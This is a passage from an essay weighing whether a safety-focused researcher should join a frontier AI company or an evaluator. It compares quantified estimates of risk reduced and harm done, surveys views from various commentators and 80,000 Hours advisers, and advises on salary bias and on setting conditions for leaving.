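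In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, so his concern is not only for future generations. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his numbers, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk. Under many of the assumptions he considers, the best course is to reach general AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. So someone who accepts his moral premise could welcome faster progress now and still oppose a company that rushes the last stage.

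### Where the positions part

Rogero thinks nobody should join a frontier AI company, and advises people who already work at one to leave. In terms of the test, he puts b close to zero, because he thinks these companies can't solve the hard problems of alignment and will stop too late. He also rejects the argument that a company job is good training for safety work, saying that the companies hire only people who could already do good research elsewhere and offer little mentoring.

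In a long exchange under his essay, readers traced much of the disagreement to a technical question. One expected successful alignment research to look like ordinary deep learning, with people watching how training shapes a model's behaviour and correcting it. If so, the best place to do it is probably inside a company. A defender of Rogero's view doubted that the methods that seem to cause the problems would also solve them, but admitted to knowing more about corporate behaviour than the technical side. The defender also doubted that company leaders would support the work. Someone who shares both doubts should put b near zero, and will then reject the job whatever the value of a day.

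People who would join only for safety work think that b can be large even if the employer is reckless. 80,000 Hours takes this view of jobs aimed at specific risks. *Ten people on the inside* goes further and imagines a company that is careless about the risk that AI might turn against it, with only about ten employees working on the problem. It argues that those ten could substantially reduce the risk, and it favors safeguards that a single team could run with little help from the rest of the company. Such safeguards would make b depend less on the goodwill of managers. But the argument compares having ten people with having none, and b would be smaller for someone who joined a large team.

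Others would do safety work only at a careful company. One of Rogero's readers thought that alignment research at OpenAI was a lost cause but that Anthropic at least seemed to be trying. The difference is how much of her work the company would use. If a careful company acts on everything she finds and a careless one on a fifth of it, b falls from 10 to 2 at the careless company, and the job there passes with the lower figures for harm but not with the higher ones. Carlsmith is close to this position. He feels more comfortable at Anthropic than he would at some of its competitors, but he wouldn't rule out safety work at a worse company.

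The most permissive position is that any job at a company one trusts is acceptable, even if it involves no safety work, provided that helping the company win makes the race safer, as in the table's last row. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Karnofsky lists successful but careful AI projects among four main ways to reduce risk, though he notes that many people in his audience assume such projects do net harm. 80,000 Hours makes trust in the company its condition for jobs in sales or pretraining.

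An adviser in the 80,000 Hours survey defends capabilities jobs at large companies for a different reason. The adviser thinks the risk depends mainly on whether the first few companies to build transformative AI can deal with one another and the public in good faith, and agree on rules that stop smaller developers from doing something rash. If an employee could honestly bring about a 1% reduction in one company's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it, the adviser thinks that could justify a capabilities job. A 0.1% reduction might be too little, and 10% would be more than enough. Anyone who can't tell whether they are having this effect should probably not do capabilities work anywhere.

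That condition is hard to meet, because a junior engineer is unlikely to change what her company's leaders believe about a rival. Another adviser calls it extremely irresponsible to speed up AI so that a more safety-minded company gets there first. The two disagree about whether any company is worth helping and how much harm the lost time does.

Some of the disagreement is also moral, and better estimates wouldn't end it. A person who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it can multiply the right-hand side of the test by some weight. On the lower numbers, the alignment job passes with any weight below about 14, but on the higher ones it fails even with a weight of 1. Someone who gives causing harm a weight of 5 would therefore accept the alignment job on the lower numbers, but she would refuse a pretraining job that removed the same 10 in a million through her influence on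 colleagues, because the weight raises its harm from 3.6 to 18. For a person who thinks speeding up AI is always wrong, no value of b is large enough.

### The researcher's two offers

Suppose the researcher would remove 6 in a million at the evaluator and hardly speed up AI at all. Leaving out the effects of the race, the company job removes 9.3 overall on the lower estimates of harm, which makes it the better choice, but adds 2 on the higher estimates. If she thinks the two cases equally likely, the company job removes 3.6 on average. It does good, but less than the evaluator job, so she should turn it down. The two jobs come out equal if she is about 71% confident in the lower estimates.

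Further reading about the value of delay probably won't make her that confident. She can learn more by asking what the job involves. If the company wants her to make its agents more reliable for customers, f might be well above 0.2. If it wants her to find out whether a model is hiding its intentions, and the product teams have no use for the method, f might be 0.05. The higher estimate of the harm then drops from 12 to 3, and the company job removes 7 in a million of risk overall, more than the evaluator job does even in the gloomier case. She may be able to negotiate the project before she accepts, which is easier than changing it afterwards.

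The company's place in the race should also count for something, and she could treat joining the leader as a slight advantage. But a small lead that passes to another company every few months is a poor reason to spend three years in a job. She could ask whether she would still take the job if the company fell behind next spring.

### Deciding when the sign is in doubt

If reasonable estimates can make the same job come out good or bad, a rule of thumb may serve her better than her own calculation. Carlsmith starts by assuming that an employee will roughly strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. So if she thinks the company does harm, she needs a particular reason to think her own work would be an exception. A research plan that would be useful even if the company ignored the rest of her advice might be such a reason. A general hope of being a good influence is not enough, and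 80,000 Hours says it probably shouldn't be a big reason to take the job.

Another rule applies to individual projects. One adviser to 80,000 Hours suggests avoiding work to remove the main obstacles to general AI, such as making large models more efficient to train, unless the work clearly benefits alignment or she can carefully limit the harm. If an alignment project might also remove such an obstacle, the adviser would talk to other people first, and expects most of these discussions to end with a decision to go ahead. The rule is useful because she can apply it after she joins, when she will know much more about what each project would do.

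Some people are also better suited than others to a job whose effects are uncertain. 80,000 Hours looks for people who understand the risks very well, question the effect of their own work, and are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. Most people probably think they are less sensitive than average, so she should ask a friend who has seen her disagree with a boss.

Pay could also bias her comparison of the two jobs. When Carlsmith announced his move, one commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year, which an evaluator is unlikely to match. Suppose the salary leads her to overestimate the value of her safety work at the company by a factor of two, so that b is really 5. With the lower estimates of harm, the company job then removes 4.3 in a million, less than the 6 in a million she would remove at the evaluator. A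 bias of that size would reverse her decision even in the case most favourable to the company, and she might not notice it.

She can reduce the problem by writing down her estimates for both jobs before she learns what the company will pay. She could also ask two people with no stake in the company to make their own estimates without seeing hers. If theirs are much lower, she may know something they don't, and she should be able to say what it is.

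### Planning to leave

The job is worth more if she is ready to quit. Suppose her work would remove 14 in a million if the company acts on her findings and only 2 if it doesn't, the two are equally likely, and the job's harm is 4. Staying for three years removes a net 4 on average, compared with 6 at the evaluator. But suppose she can tell after six months whether the company acts on her findings, and would move to the evaluator if it doesn't. Taking the company job then removes a net 7.3 on average, which makes it the better choice.

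That result depends on the evaluator still being willing to hire her. If it isn't, and she does nothing useful after she leaves, the average is only 4.8. Before she accepts the company's offer, she should ask the evaluator whether it would consider hiring her in six months, and whether it would matter if she still owned shares in the company. An encouraging answer wouldn't guarantee her a job, but a refusal would be strong evidence that she can't count on moving there later.

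The plan also depends on her leaving, and people who mean to leave often don't. One adviser in the survey described staff who are comfortable in a capabilities job, keep getting promoted, and never get around to the safety work they care about most. Another wouldn't be surprised to hear of someone who joined OpenAI or DeepMind to gain skills, made friends there, and ended up saying the risk is overblown, without having heard an argument that would have convinced them at the start.

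She can take her conditions for quitting directly from the test. She might decide to leave if, after a year, none of her findings has changed a training run or a release, since b would then be much lower than she had hoped. For f, she could keep a record of her projects and leave if more than half of her time has gone to work she would describe to a stranger as product improvement. A transfer to a capabilities team would be a reason to leave at once, unless she would have accepted that job in the first place.

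She should also set a date for reconsidering the whole decision, outside the weeks before her shares vest. If she has become less worried about AI by then and can't name the evidence that changed her mind, she should use her original estimates.
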